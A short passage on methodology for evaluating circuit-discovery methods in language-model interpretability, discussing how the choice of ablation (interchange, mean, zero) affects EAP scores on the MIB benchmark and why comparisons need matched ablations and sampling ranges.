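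The ablation used for discovery also matters. On Llama-3.1, EAP had an average CMD of 0.08 when it scored edges with interchange ablation, which MIB also uses for evaluation, and 0.15 with mean ablation. A fair comparison of two methods should use the same ablation for both during discovery, unless the ablation is itself under study.

Each curve also needs a range from repeated samples, since a gap smaller than that range may disappear with new prompts. A ranking can also reverse under another ablation, as EAP-GP's did, so it is worth repeating the evaluation with a second one. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, hidden units gave the smallest circuits and RelP did better than integrated gradients under both mean and zero ablation.
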